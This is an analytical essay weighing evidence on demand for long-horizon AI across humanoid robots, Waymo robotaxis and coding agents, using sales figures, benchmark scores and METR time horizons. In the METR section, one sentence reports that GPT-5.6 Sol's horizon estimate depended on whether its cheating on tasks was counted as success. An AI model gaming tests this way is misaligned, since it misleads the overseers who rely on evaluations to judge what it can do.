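Here t ranges from 0 to 1, and x is the human's movement when t is 0 and pure noise when t is 1. The model takes x, t and the camera images as input and learns to estimate ε − a, the direction from the movement to the noise. To control the robot, the model starts from pure noise and takes several small steps in the opposite direction, which turn the noise into a movement that suits the scene.

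This procedure doesn't look far ahead, but the robot can still complete a task that lasts several minutes because the model also estimates which stage of the task it has reached. Larchenko and colleagues derived these stages, between two and nine for each task, from steps that people had labelled in the demonstrations. They also replaced the text instruction with a learned code for each task. The model can carry out a long chain of dependent steps, but people have already supplied most of the method.

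### Planning as a separate module

When a robot has to work out the steps for itself, developers often give that job to a second model. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a report by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team, calls the two parts the orchestrator and the action model. If the task is to pack a suitcase for London, the orchestrator might look up the owner's itinerary and the weather forecast, infer that a rain jacket is needed, and send the action model an instruction to pack it. The action model breaks that instruction into movements of a few seconds each, such as picking up the jacket. The orchestrator checks whether the jacket has been packed and determines when to go on to the next item.

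The orchestrator does not control the robot's motors directly. It calls the action model as a tool, as it does web search, and could in principle send the same instructions to a person. One program in the machine therefore pursues the goal while another controls the hardware, and a developer can improve or replace either separately.

Figure AI, an American humanoid company, divides the work among three networks in its Helix 02 system, according to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*. One corrects the robot's balance a thousand times a second, another turns sensor readings into joint movements 200 times a second, and a third handles language and planning. Dir.bg's *Unitree представи AI модел, който позволява на хуманоидни роботи да мислят* describes a system from the Chinese company Unitree that instead uses a single model to interpret commands,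 plan and control the whole body. Dividing the work is therefore a design choice, though even in Unitree's demonstrations the goals were short, such as putting a pillow on a sofa or finding a medicine on a shelf.

### Tests on long household tasks

The BEHAVIOR Challenge is a competition that tests robot software on simulated household tasks. The 2025 edition had 50 tasks, which took 6.6 minutes on average, according to *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025). The 2026 edition has 100, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. For each task, people steered the simulated robot through 200 demonstrations, and the software gets 1.5 times their average time. An attempt succeeds fully only if it meets every condition of the goal, but it earns partial credit for the share it meets.

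Larchenko and colleagues finished ninth in 2026, fully succeeding in 27.3% of attempts and scoring 0.446 out of 1 with partial credit. For some tasks they replaced their VLA with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general model that controlled the robot by calling programs for observing and moving. Across 14 tasks, Astra averaged 0.639 and the VLA 0.108. But the team had picked those tasks because Astra did better on them in earlier trials, and Astra had practised on similar cases. Astra also moved the robot in a different way, so the gap can't be credited to better planning alone.

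*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), by a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, reports a higher score on the same 100 tasks. The complete system succeeded fully in 45.4% of attempts. It includes a coordinating model that keeps track of the goal, identifies why an attempt failed and describes how the next one should differ. Without it, the action models succeeded fully in 40.6% of attempts, so the coordinator added only 4.8 percentage points.

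Success rates on real robots are not much higher, even for shorter tasks. The Shanghai team's action model succeeded in 58% of attempts at 12 tabletop tasks. The Chinese company X Square Robot reported a 55.1% success rate on 312 tasks its model hadn't been specifically trained for, according to Exame's *IA para robôs chineses acerta pouco mais da metade das tarefas inéditas* (2026). In Figure's best-known demonstration, its humanoid unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions over four minutes, without human help. But the dishes were plastic, and Figure didn't say how many attempts the robot needed.

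These jobs are short by the standards of software agents. A six-minute household task involves dozens of dependent movements but few open decisions, and no robot in these tests has to decide what a household needs over the next month.

### Orders, shipments and working hours

The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* reports that humanoid makers have attracted billions of dollars but sold few robots. The International Federation of Robotics, in its first count of humanoids, found that suppliers sold about 7,000 for industrial and professional use in 2025, roughly one for every 86 industrial robots installed that year. The count excludes consumer and military models. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, put the number installed that year at about 20,000, of which only a few thousand were working.

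Estimates for 2026 differ even more. Bank of America expects makers to ship 90,000 humanoids worldwide. An HSBC analyst expects China to ship about three times as many as in 2025. If either count of 2025 sales is right, that would leave the world total well short of 90,000.

Many of the machines sold so far don't do productive work. The federation's secretary general said that many of the 2025 humanoids went to research institutions and to companies that use them to generate training data. Zhou thinks most of the idle ones went to entertainment. The HSBC analyst attributes about half of Chinese demand to factories, 30% to government and private programmes, and 20% to exhibitions and demonstrations, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026).

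Humanoids' factory jobs are mostly narrow. Nexithon Technologies describes an eight-hour trial in which a Chinese robot called the G2 completed 2,283 tasks without an error, or one about every 13 seconds. Like a thermostat, the robot ran for a long time but had a short time horizon.

Agility Robotics, an American company whose humanoid Digit mostly moves plastic crates called totes, shows how large the gap can be between the orders a company receives and the work its robots do. It listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange in November 2026 and disclosed an unusual amount about its business in its filings. The figures below come from Nexithon Technologies and *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026).

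| Measure | Agility's figure |
|---|---|
| Orders | More than $300 million, for 1,000 robots of the new Digit 5 model |
| Digit 5 robots built | About 10 |
| Digits at GXO, its best-known customer | 3 |
| Working hours, all robots and sites | More than 65,000 |
| Revenue in 2025 | $1.8 million |
| Revenue in the first half of 2026 | $174,362 |

The 65,000 hours are about what 32 full-time employees work in a year. If the thousand robots on order all started at once, they would match that total in eight or nine shifts. Agility plans to rent out the Digit 5 for about $8,500 a month. At that price, the revenue for the first half of 2026 would cover the rent on between three and four robots. The fall from 2025 may reflect timing more than demand, since Agility sold no robots outright in those six months and was about to introduce a new model.

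The $300 million is also weaker evidence of demand than it looks. All of it comes from one customer with ties to Agility, and it depends on the robots meeting agreed milestones and specifications. The customer also holds warrants (rights to buy shares) that take effect as it deploys the robots, so it has a reason to order Digits apart from the work they would do.

GXO, a logistics company, has no such stake in the order, so its experience is more informative. Digits have moved more than 100,000 totes at its warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, since 2024, or about 140 a day over two years. Neither company has published how many hours the work took. In October 2026, GXO announced that it would use Digits at two more sites. Its chief executive said that the company had not yet made a return on its humanoids and expected one in a couple of years.

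GXO is also working with the American company Apptronik, whose humanoid is called Apollo. The companies plan to deploy up to 1,000 Apollos over four years, starting in North America in late 2027, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). The rollout depends on trials that begin in 2027, in which each use has to meet targets for productivity, safety and operations, so GXO in effect has an option to deploy the robots. The planned jobs are short tasks, which include picking, packing, sorting and moving totes.

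Carmakers are at a similar stage, with pilots that the federation says involve "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots". Figure kept a humanoid at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, for eleven months, until November 2025, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *La Chine dévoile un robot soldat humanoïde qui dirige des chiens-robots* (2026). A pilot that long is a serious test of whether a machine can withstand factory work, but it isn't a large-scale purchase. Hyundai plans to put more than 25,000 Atlas humanoids in its own and Kia's factories by 2028. Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, which makes Atlas, so it would be buying from itself, much as Google did with its cooling system.

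### People steering the robots

Sales figures don't show whether a robot acts autonomously or a person operates it. In December 2026, a Chinese state television report about a combat robot from the defence company Norinco showed a humanoid copying the movements of a journalist in a motion-capture suit. Norinco said its robot could also patrol autonomously, but La Nouvelle Tribune noted that nobody had independently verified this. A company that buys a humanoid for teleoperation is paying for a way to use human labour remotely or in dangerous places.

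Teleoperation also provides training data for many robots. The BEHAVIOR demonstrations came from people steering a simulated robot, and Unitree has published recordings of people remotely guiding its robots through cleaning and other chores. Some customers buy humanoids mainly to make such recordings. They are investing in better future robots, and the robot's current ability to pursue goals has little influence on their decision to buy.

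People may also step in when a working robot gets stuck. Agility reports that Digit is about 98% accurate at GXO while "on-task", but Nexithon Technologies found no company that publishes the share of tasks needing a person. The economics depend heavily on that share. Robots replace a lot of labour if one remote operator can supervise 50 of them, but if each robot needs an operator most of the time, the buyer pays for the robot and still pays for most of the labour.

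### Why humanoids sell slowly

A warehouse manager might decide against a humanoid because its hands are too clumsy, without having any opinion about goal-directed AI. When DeepMind tested its Gemini Robotics 2 model on Apptronik's Apollo, the robot picked objects up from a table in 68.4% of attempts and from the floor in 45.7%, according to Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*. With a different pair of hands, it unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36%. A better planner would hardly help with fitting a light bulb, because the steps are obvious.

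Small error rates also add up over a long task. Suppose a robot has to complete 61 actions, as in Figure's dishwasher demonstration, and any failure ruins the job. If each action succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds only 54% of the time. At 98% it succeeds 29% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 94% of the time. A robot with a perfect plan can therefore still fail at most long tasks, which makes poor dexterity look like poor planning in an overall success rate. Noticing a mistake and trying again helps a lot. In the Shanghai team's pour-over coffee tests, adding a small network that took account of the failed attempt raised the recovery rate at one step from 14% to 94%.

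Price is another obstacle. Agility expects to sell a Digit 5 for about $200,000, plus $20,000 for installation and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, for a total of about $400,000 over five years. The purchase price alone is ten times the average industrial robot price that Kording and Marinescu cite, although an industrial arm also needs fittings and programming. Whether a rented Digit is cheaper than a worker depends on how many hours it runs. At $8,500 a month, it costs $50 an hour if it runs 170 hours a month, about one full-time shift, and $17 an hour if it runs 500.

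The International Federation of Robotics adds in *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* that humanoids have to compete with existing automation on speed, energy use and maintenance costs, and to meet industry standards for safety and durability. Safety is harder for a machine that walks, because cutting the power stops an arm bolted to the floor behind a fence but may make a humanoid fall on someone. Developers seem to see the same obstacles. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presents DeepMind's newest robot model as an improvement in dexterity, reliability and safety.

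All of these problems come from having a body, and a software agent that plans equally well has none of them. Weak humanoid sales therefore don't show how much demand there is for long-horizon goal pursuit, especially since few of these buyers have had the chance to choose between a robot that plans well and one that doesn't.

### Whether robots need planning to sell

Some developers would say that this underrates planning. Factories already have cheap, fast arms for work that never changes, so a general-purpose robot has to justify its price by switching between jobs. It loses much of that advantage if an engineer has to set up each job. On this view, buyers are waiting for robots that can take a broad instruction and work out the rest, and embodiment will become valuable at scale only when combined with goal pursuit. The Chengdu Humanoid Robot Innovation Center describes its planning system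 this way in Global Times' *China unveils 'super brain' enabling robots to autonomously carry out long-horizon tasks*, and its researchers expect such progress to turn humanoids from laboratory exhibits into assistants in factories and homes.

DeepMind's 2025 tests support part of this. Its team gave two-armed robots eight long tasks, such as sorting rubbish by local rules or putting a desk back as it had been. The robots failed 44.5% of subtasks with a general-purpose model as the orchestrator, and 22% with one that DeepMind had trained to reason about physical scenes. The action model was the same in both cases. Most of the improvement came from fewer planning errors, which fell from 25.5% to 9%. The team concluded that combining reliable control with high-level reasoning is "the critical path" to useful robots.

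The contrast is starker in *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026). A widely used VLA succeeded in 95% of attempts when told which object to move and where. It never succeeded when it had to infer the object, such as glue to fix a mug. A system with a reasoning layer succeeded every time. There were only five attempts at each task, but the difference is too large to be luck. Still, the VLA failed because it didn't understand the request, and a robot could overcome that without looking further ahead, since choosing the glue is a single decision.

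Robots can also fail because of poor planning. *When Robots Do the Chores* (2026) tested planning without motor control, so models only had to decide what a household robot should do. The best model met 59% of the goals and fully completed 16% of the tasks. These were older models, including GPT-5, and newer ones would probably do better.

Other experiments point to the body as the bottleneck. *PAIR* (2026) tested robots on household tasks that include operating smart appliances. Adding a planner to either of two VLAs slightly lowered the share of subtasks they completed, and the robots failed the tasks even when the researchers supplied a perfect plan. Almost every attempt required the robot to put something down in the right place, which the robots managed 1.2% of the time. The planner also often replaced an instruction after five seconds, before the robot had finished.

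Letting the planner send commands to the appliances over the network did help in *PAIR*. Success at operating devices rose from 0.4% to about 14%, because this direct actuation let the planner switch something on without using the robot's hands.

*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) separately varied the planner, which chooses what the robot should do, and the action model, which controls its movements, and found that both mattered. With the action model held fixed, success on long tasks ranged from 47% to 58% across five planners. With the planner held fixed, replacing a smaller action model with a larger one raised success from 41% to 52%, while a version of the smaller model with extra training in simulation reached only 7.5%.

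The developers are probably right that general-purpose robots need some planning, at least for homes and other places where the work keeps changing. It is less clear that they need it in a warehouse, where other software can decide which totes to move and when. GXO has ordered more Digits for a job that requires almost no planning by the robot. A household robot needs to plan only minutes ahead, or perhaps an afternoon. A humanoid that could tidy any kitchen might sell in the millions, but its owner would still give it one evening's chores at a time.

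## Robotaxis

Unlike humanoids, driverless taxis already carry hundreds of thousands of paying customers a week. They also allow a test of the most common comparison in the debate, between Google Maps and a driverless car. Karnofsky uses Google Maps as his main example of a tool, and Gwern thinks its users would rather have the car. The best-documented service is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

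The comparison leaves out the ordinary taxi, whose passengers also get a journey instead of directions.

| Way of travelling | Who chooses the destination | Who chooses the route | Who steers and brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own car with Google Maps | The driver | The driver, with the app's advice | The driver |
| Ordinary taxi | The passenger | The taxi driver, often with an app's advice | The taxi driver |
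| Waymo | The passenger, within the service area | Software | Software |

Long before software could drive, taxis had shown that many people would rather pay for a ride than drive themselves with a map. A Waymo removes the taxi's hired driver, so robotaxi sales are evidence about replacing drivers.

### What the software decides and what people decide

The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. A Level 1 car has a single automated function and a Level 2 car combines several, but the driver has to stay engaged. At Level 3 the car handles everything under certain conditions while a person stays ready to take over. A Level 4 car doesn't need that person as long as the conditions hold, and a Level 5 car would drive itself under all conditions. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who compared Waymo's crash record with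 that of human drivers, place Waymo's service at Level 4.

The levels of driving automation measure how much a car relies on a human driver and where it can drive without one, not how far ahead it plans. A Level 5 car could drive through a blizzard in any country and still have no goal beyond completing its current trip.

A Waymo passenger picks a destination inside a fixed area, which in Las Vegas covered only 24 square miles in October 2026. The software plans the route, follows the traffic rules and avoids obstacles without anyone approving each manoeuvre. Remote approval would hardly be possible, because a car at 30 miles an hour travels about 27 metres in two seconds. Anyone approving its manoeuvres would have to watch the road continuously, which is most of a driver's job, so approval would take about as much labour as driving the car by hand.

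Waymo employs remote staff to assist its cars. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), they don't continuously monitor the cars but answer questions from the software, which can use or reject their advice. Only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla, which runs a rival service, lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour.

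Waymo reverses the roles in the Google Maps example, with people giving advice and software deciding whether to follow it. The software can follow bad advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a critical report on seven driverless-car companies from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation involving a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker.

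All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their staff step in. California's regulator has since published some figures, which Hubbard (2026) analyses in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo's cars made 161,824 stops for remote help in the state between July and September 2026. That is about four for every 100 rides, or one every 206 miles. The count covers stops, so it may miss advice that staff gave to moving cars.

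Even occasional requests for help can overwhelm the staff if they all come at once. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dead signal as a junction where everyone stops and takes turns, but many stopped and waited for help. Cars stood still for two minutes or more almost 1,600 times that day, and people had to move about 60 cars manually, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises an investigation by *Fast Company*.

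### Scale and safety

In October 2026 Waymo was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 American metropolitan areas, according to TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown*. Waymo had announced the same figure in March. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, thinks the true figure has risen to between 550,000 and 700,000, because the fleet has grown to 4,488 vehicles and now drives about 6 million miles a week. It thinks Waymo is very unlikely to reach its target of a million weekly rides by the end of the year.

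More miles don't always mean more rides, though. In California, Waymo drove 18% more miles in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides, and 47.9% of the miles had no rider aboard. Demand then recovered, and Waymo gave a record 1.53 million rides in the state in September. Tesla is expanding from a much smaller base. It had 42 driverless vehicles registered in Texas in May and more than 1,500 in November, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026).

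The safety evidence for city streets is strong. Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and reported 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It reported 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, with about 3 compared to about 58 for human drivers.

The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the same areas, including people who were drunk or texting, weighted towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. Someone choosing between a Waymo and a taxi would want a comparison with taxi drivers, but Waymo says no public data allow one. Newer cars account for little of the gap between Waymo and human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo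 miles, which found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for the overall driving population and 90% fewer than for people driving the latest cars.

Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after several entered active construction zones, and the company stopped freeway driving nationwide, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Federal investigators are also examining why its cars kept passing stopped school buses after a software update meant to prevent this.

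### Paying to remove the driver

Waymo's own figures suggest that it has removed much of the labour of driving. In February 2026 it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, for 3,000 cars and 400,000 rides a week. That is about 11,760 hours of remote work a week, or 1.8 minutes per ride. Waymo (2025) reported more than 14 million trips and 3.8 million hours of riding that year, an average of about 16 minutes per trip. A human driver would have worked for all 16 minutes and for the time it took to reach the passenger. This estimate leaves out the people who clean, charge and repair the cars.

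Waymo's robotaxi business is not yet profitable. Alphabet reports Waymo's results as part of a division called Other Bets, which lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.50 for every dollar of revenue (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). The loss was $1.43 billion a year earlier (Infobae, 2026, *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo*). The division also includes an internet business, and Waymo is spending heavily on new cities, so these totals don't show what an ordinary ride costs.

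A rough estimate on the website Live in the Future suggests that the car is the main expense, with depreciation of $43,750 a year for Waymo's older vehicles and $25,000 for its newer ones, compared with $1,867 for remote assistance. The remote assistance figure looks too low, because it divides 70 salaries of $80,000 among 3,000 cars, and keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes about 4.2 times as many employees. That would raise the cost to roughly $7,800 per car. Paying drivers $20 an hour for 14 hours a day would cost about $102,000 a year per car. But drivers for services such as Uber usually supply their own cars, so an operator that replaces them has to buy and maintain a fleet.

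Like a taxi, a robotaxi saves passengers from having to drive. Waymo also advertises privacy, saying that riders use the time to work, relax or talk without anyone judging them. Some passengers may also pay for the lower risk of a crash. Directions cannot replace a ride for people who are blind or too frail to drive, and organisations that represent them have welcomed the service. None of these customers needs a car that makes plans beyond the journey.

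### Whether driving is a complex goal

Waymo's public affairs manager told an audience in San Antonio that the service was "simply a tool that people can use where it makes the most sense". In Karnofsky's terms, a robotaxi is an agent because it drives the route it calculates. Drexler would call it a service. It is harder to say how far a robotaxi pursues goals during a ride.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give Waymo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same score only on goal complexity, where both get 4 out of 5. They rate Waymo 4 and Claude 3 on autonomy, because the car can do all the driving in suitable conditions, whereas they expect Claude to need human input on critical decisions. They also rate Waymo 4 and Claude 3 on efficacy, because the car directly affects the physical world. The car's advantages over Claude therefore correspond closely to what Waymo sells, which is driverless transport.

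A good argument for the 4 on goal complexity is that a driver has to get many things right at once. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count a goal as more complex when it involves several objectives or when the system has to achieve it within constraints. A car must reach the destination without hitting anyone, breaking the law or making its passenger sick, and these aims often conflict. Waymo's failures show how hard it is to balance them. In April and May 2026 its cars drove at speed into freeway construction zones, partly because the software was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", according to a recall notice quoted in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

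The case against relies on another measure that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest, the length of the plan a task requires, judged by how long people take over similar tasks. The average ride lasts about 16 minutes, and most decisions stop mattering much sooner. A wrong freeway exit can affect the next ten minutes, but which gap the car chooses when changing lanes is usually irrelevant within seconds. On a trip twice as long, the car makes about twice as many decisions, each about as hard as before.

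AlphaGo's score supports the same conclusion. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give it only a 2 because it pursues the single goal of winning, though they acknowledge that this takes a complex sequence of actions. A game of Go can last more than 200 moves, and an early stone may decide a fight a hundred moves later. AlphaGo's decisions probably depend on one another over a longer sequence than a taxi's do, yet the taxi scores two points higher. The scale evidently gives more weight to pursuing many goals than to planning far ahead.

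A score of 4 requires breaking a complex goal into subgoals, and the car does little of this, which could justify a somewhat lower score. The passenger supplies the destination, and traffic law and Waymo's engineers supply most of the subgoals. Claude, when asked to investigate a subject, has to decide for itself what to look up first and when it has found enough. But a much lower score would not be justified, because the car still has to work out its own sequence of turns and manoeuvres on streets where conditions are never quite the same.

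The score of 4 is a reasonable measure of how difficult driving is, but not of how far ahead the system plans. Two separate scores would avoid confusing these, one for how many constraints a system must handle at once and one for how long and open-ended its plans are. Waymo would score high on the first and low on the second, while a program that spends days on a literature review might do the reverse.

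### What robotaxi growth supports

Half a million paid rides a week is much better evidence of demand than the humanoid makers have, because members of the public are buying the product and using it for its intended purpose. The losses weaken this evidence a little, since Waymo's fares may not cover its costs and some passengers might go back to ordinary taxis if prices rose. Waymo also raised $16 billion from investors in February 2026, at a valuation of $126 billion, and borrowed another $5 billion in October. When it announced the February round, Waymo (2026) described its technology as the most advanced example of AI "in the physical world" and promised to expand to more than 20 additional cities. Its backers are betting that software can replace drivers in many places, which doesn't require software that decides for itself what to do over several years.

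A taxi company needs long-term plans for which cities to enter, which vehicles to buy and how to win over regulators. Waymo, for example, is already hiring and building in Toronto, where it expects its first riders in 2028. If it handed such decisions to an AI system and the system did well, that would be evidence of demand for long-horizon goal pursuit. But the system could do this work from an office computer, and it would be just as useful to a company with human drivers.

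Between rides, a robotaxi needs instructions about where to wait, charge or collect its next passenger. Sending cars towards a stadium an hour before a match ends takes more foresight than any single ride. But a dispatch program could send the same instructions to human taxi drivers, so it doesn't need to control the cars directly.

Robotaxis could still help long-horizon AI indirectly. People who trust driverless cars might more readily accept other systems that act without approval, though a serious accident might make them less willing to. Either change would affect what people are willing to allow, but would not show that they want AI with long-term goals.

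Navigation apps remain popular alongside robotaxis, and Alphabet offers both. This shows that advice can keep its value after a system that acts becomes available, especially for people who already own a car and don't see driving it as a burden. It doesn't show that they prefer advice, because few people have had the choice on equal terms. Waymo serves only 15 metropolitan areas, and its rides cost money while Google Maps is free to drivers. The popularity of navigation apps also doesn't refute Gwern, who claims only that markets push toward systems that act.

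A better test would be whether households sell their cars once driverless rides are cheap and easy to get. Texas Public Radio reports that the technology could change how families own and use vehicles, but nobody yet knows by how much. If many families gave up driving, they would need directions less and Gwern's prediction about Google Maps would look right, although they would still tell the car where to go.

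## Software agents that work for hours without a body

A robotaxi controls a heavy machine but rarely needs to plan beyond the current ride, whereas a coding agent can pursue a goal through hundreds of dependent steps while working only with data. AI companies already use coding agents on a large scale, so these agents offer a fairly direct test of whether anyone will pay for AI that pursues long-horizon goals without controlling hardware.

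### How a coding agent works

A coding agent consists of a language model and a control program, often called a scaffold. The model can only produce text. The scaffold gives it a goal and a list of tools, such as commands for reading a file, editing it or running a test. When the model's text contains a request to use a tool, the scaffold runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the model's output indicates that it has finished or the agent reaches a limit on time or text.

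Suppose an online shop's invoices are sometimes wrong by a penny. The agent might search for the code that calculates tax, plan and make a change to how it rounds, and run the shop's tests. Forty tests pass, but one for refunds now fails. The error message shows that refunds use a separate rounding rule, so the agent undoes its edit, writes one rule for both tax and refunds, and runs the tests again. The model itself doesn't change during the job, but it can take account of failed fixes by using the growing record of the work.

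Software suits this loop unusually well. A test may take only seconds, and an agent can undo a bad edit by restoring the previous version of the file, whereas a household robot cannot undo breaking a plate.

According to One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots*, people used to ask an AI for one step, check it and ask for the next, but for valuable work they increasingly hand over the whole job. This shifts much of the planning from the person to the software.

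### METR's latest time horizons

To estimate a model's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time), METR gives it six separate attempts at each task and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If β is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of h, because an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1.

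Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, fits that pattern. Its 50% horizon was roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts its 80% horizon at 4 hours. By the same formula, it would be 99% reliable only on tasks of under ten minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, all very short.

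A model can be much more reliable on some tasks than on others of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't give its chance of success on each task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The values up to Claude Opus 4.6 in the following table come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last value comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information.

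| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early 2026) | About 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | About a working week |

Faisal gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months for recent models. The values for 2026 are much less certain than the earlier ones. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks available. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite took people 16 hours or more. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours with cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success, but METR considered neither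 figure robust.

The same proportional increase in an AI system's time horizon is harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for them. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

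METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, added some open-ended tasks and much longer ones, for which most of the human completion times are estimates. In one open-ended task, models had to design tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models have improved somewhat at designing tests. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

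Most of METR's older tasks were long but had answers a program could check. The steep rise in the table is therefore strong evidence that models can handle longer chains of steps, but weaker evidence that they can decide what is worth doing.

### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report from November 2026, covers the tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. In October the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

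Success depended heavily on the kind of work. The figures for technical questions and for building environments come from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
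| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

This variation makes the rise since March harder to interpret, because OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated. Suppose 90% of the tasks were originally coding tasks of the hardest kind and the rest were monitoring tasks, and the coding share later fell to 60%. With success rates fixed at 25% for coding and 79% for monitoring, the overall rate would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. The models did improve on METR's tests over the same period, so at least part of the rise probably reflects better agents, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much.

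OpenAI's figures also imply a much shorter horizon than METR's. If the two groups of tasks took people about 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the logarithmic midpoints of their ranges), METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about two and a quarter hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's tests is a working week, about 18 times as long as the two and a quarter hours. Naam adjusts OpenAI's data for ambiguous requests and faulty tools and also gets an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, and gets nine minutes from similar Google data.

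Part of the gap comes from the people METR uses for comparison. They are skilled but new to the project, whereas OpenAI's researchers know their own systems and would need less time for the same job. METR's tasks are also tidier than real work. According to METR's own list of differences, quoted in Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, the tasks don't involve cooperating or competing with others, and few penalize a single mistake heavily.

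An agent that often fails can still be worth using if someone can check its work quickly. Suppose a job takes a researcher three hours, the agent succeeds 46% of the time, and checking the result takes half an hour. A researcher who delegates the job always spends the half hour checking and 54% of the time must also do the job, for an average of 2.1 hours. Ignoring the agent's price, delegation saves time whenever the success rate exceeds the checking time divided by the time the researcher would take to do the job, which here is 17%. If checking took two hours, the agent would have to succeed more than 67% of the time. Buyers may therefore give agents longer programming jobs, which tests can check, well before they trust the same agents with shorter jobs that require judgement.

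### Spending and supervision

OpenAI's researchers are using agents far more than they did a few months ago. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. That rose to $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. At the 90th percentile, daily use rose from more than $7,000 in mid-August to $23,000 in October.

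OpenAI both develops and uses these agents, as Google did with its cooling system, so these amounts are not market prices. But computing that goes to agents can't go to experiments, so the researchers are giving up something they value. When OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answers were 30% of their team's computing and, in a separate question, 40% of its people. In another survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). Both surveys posed hypothetical choices to people who build the product.

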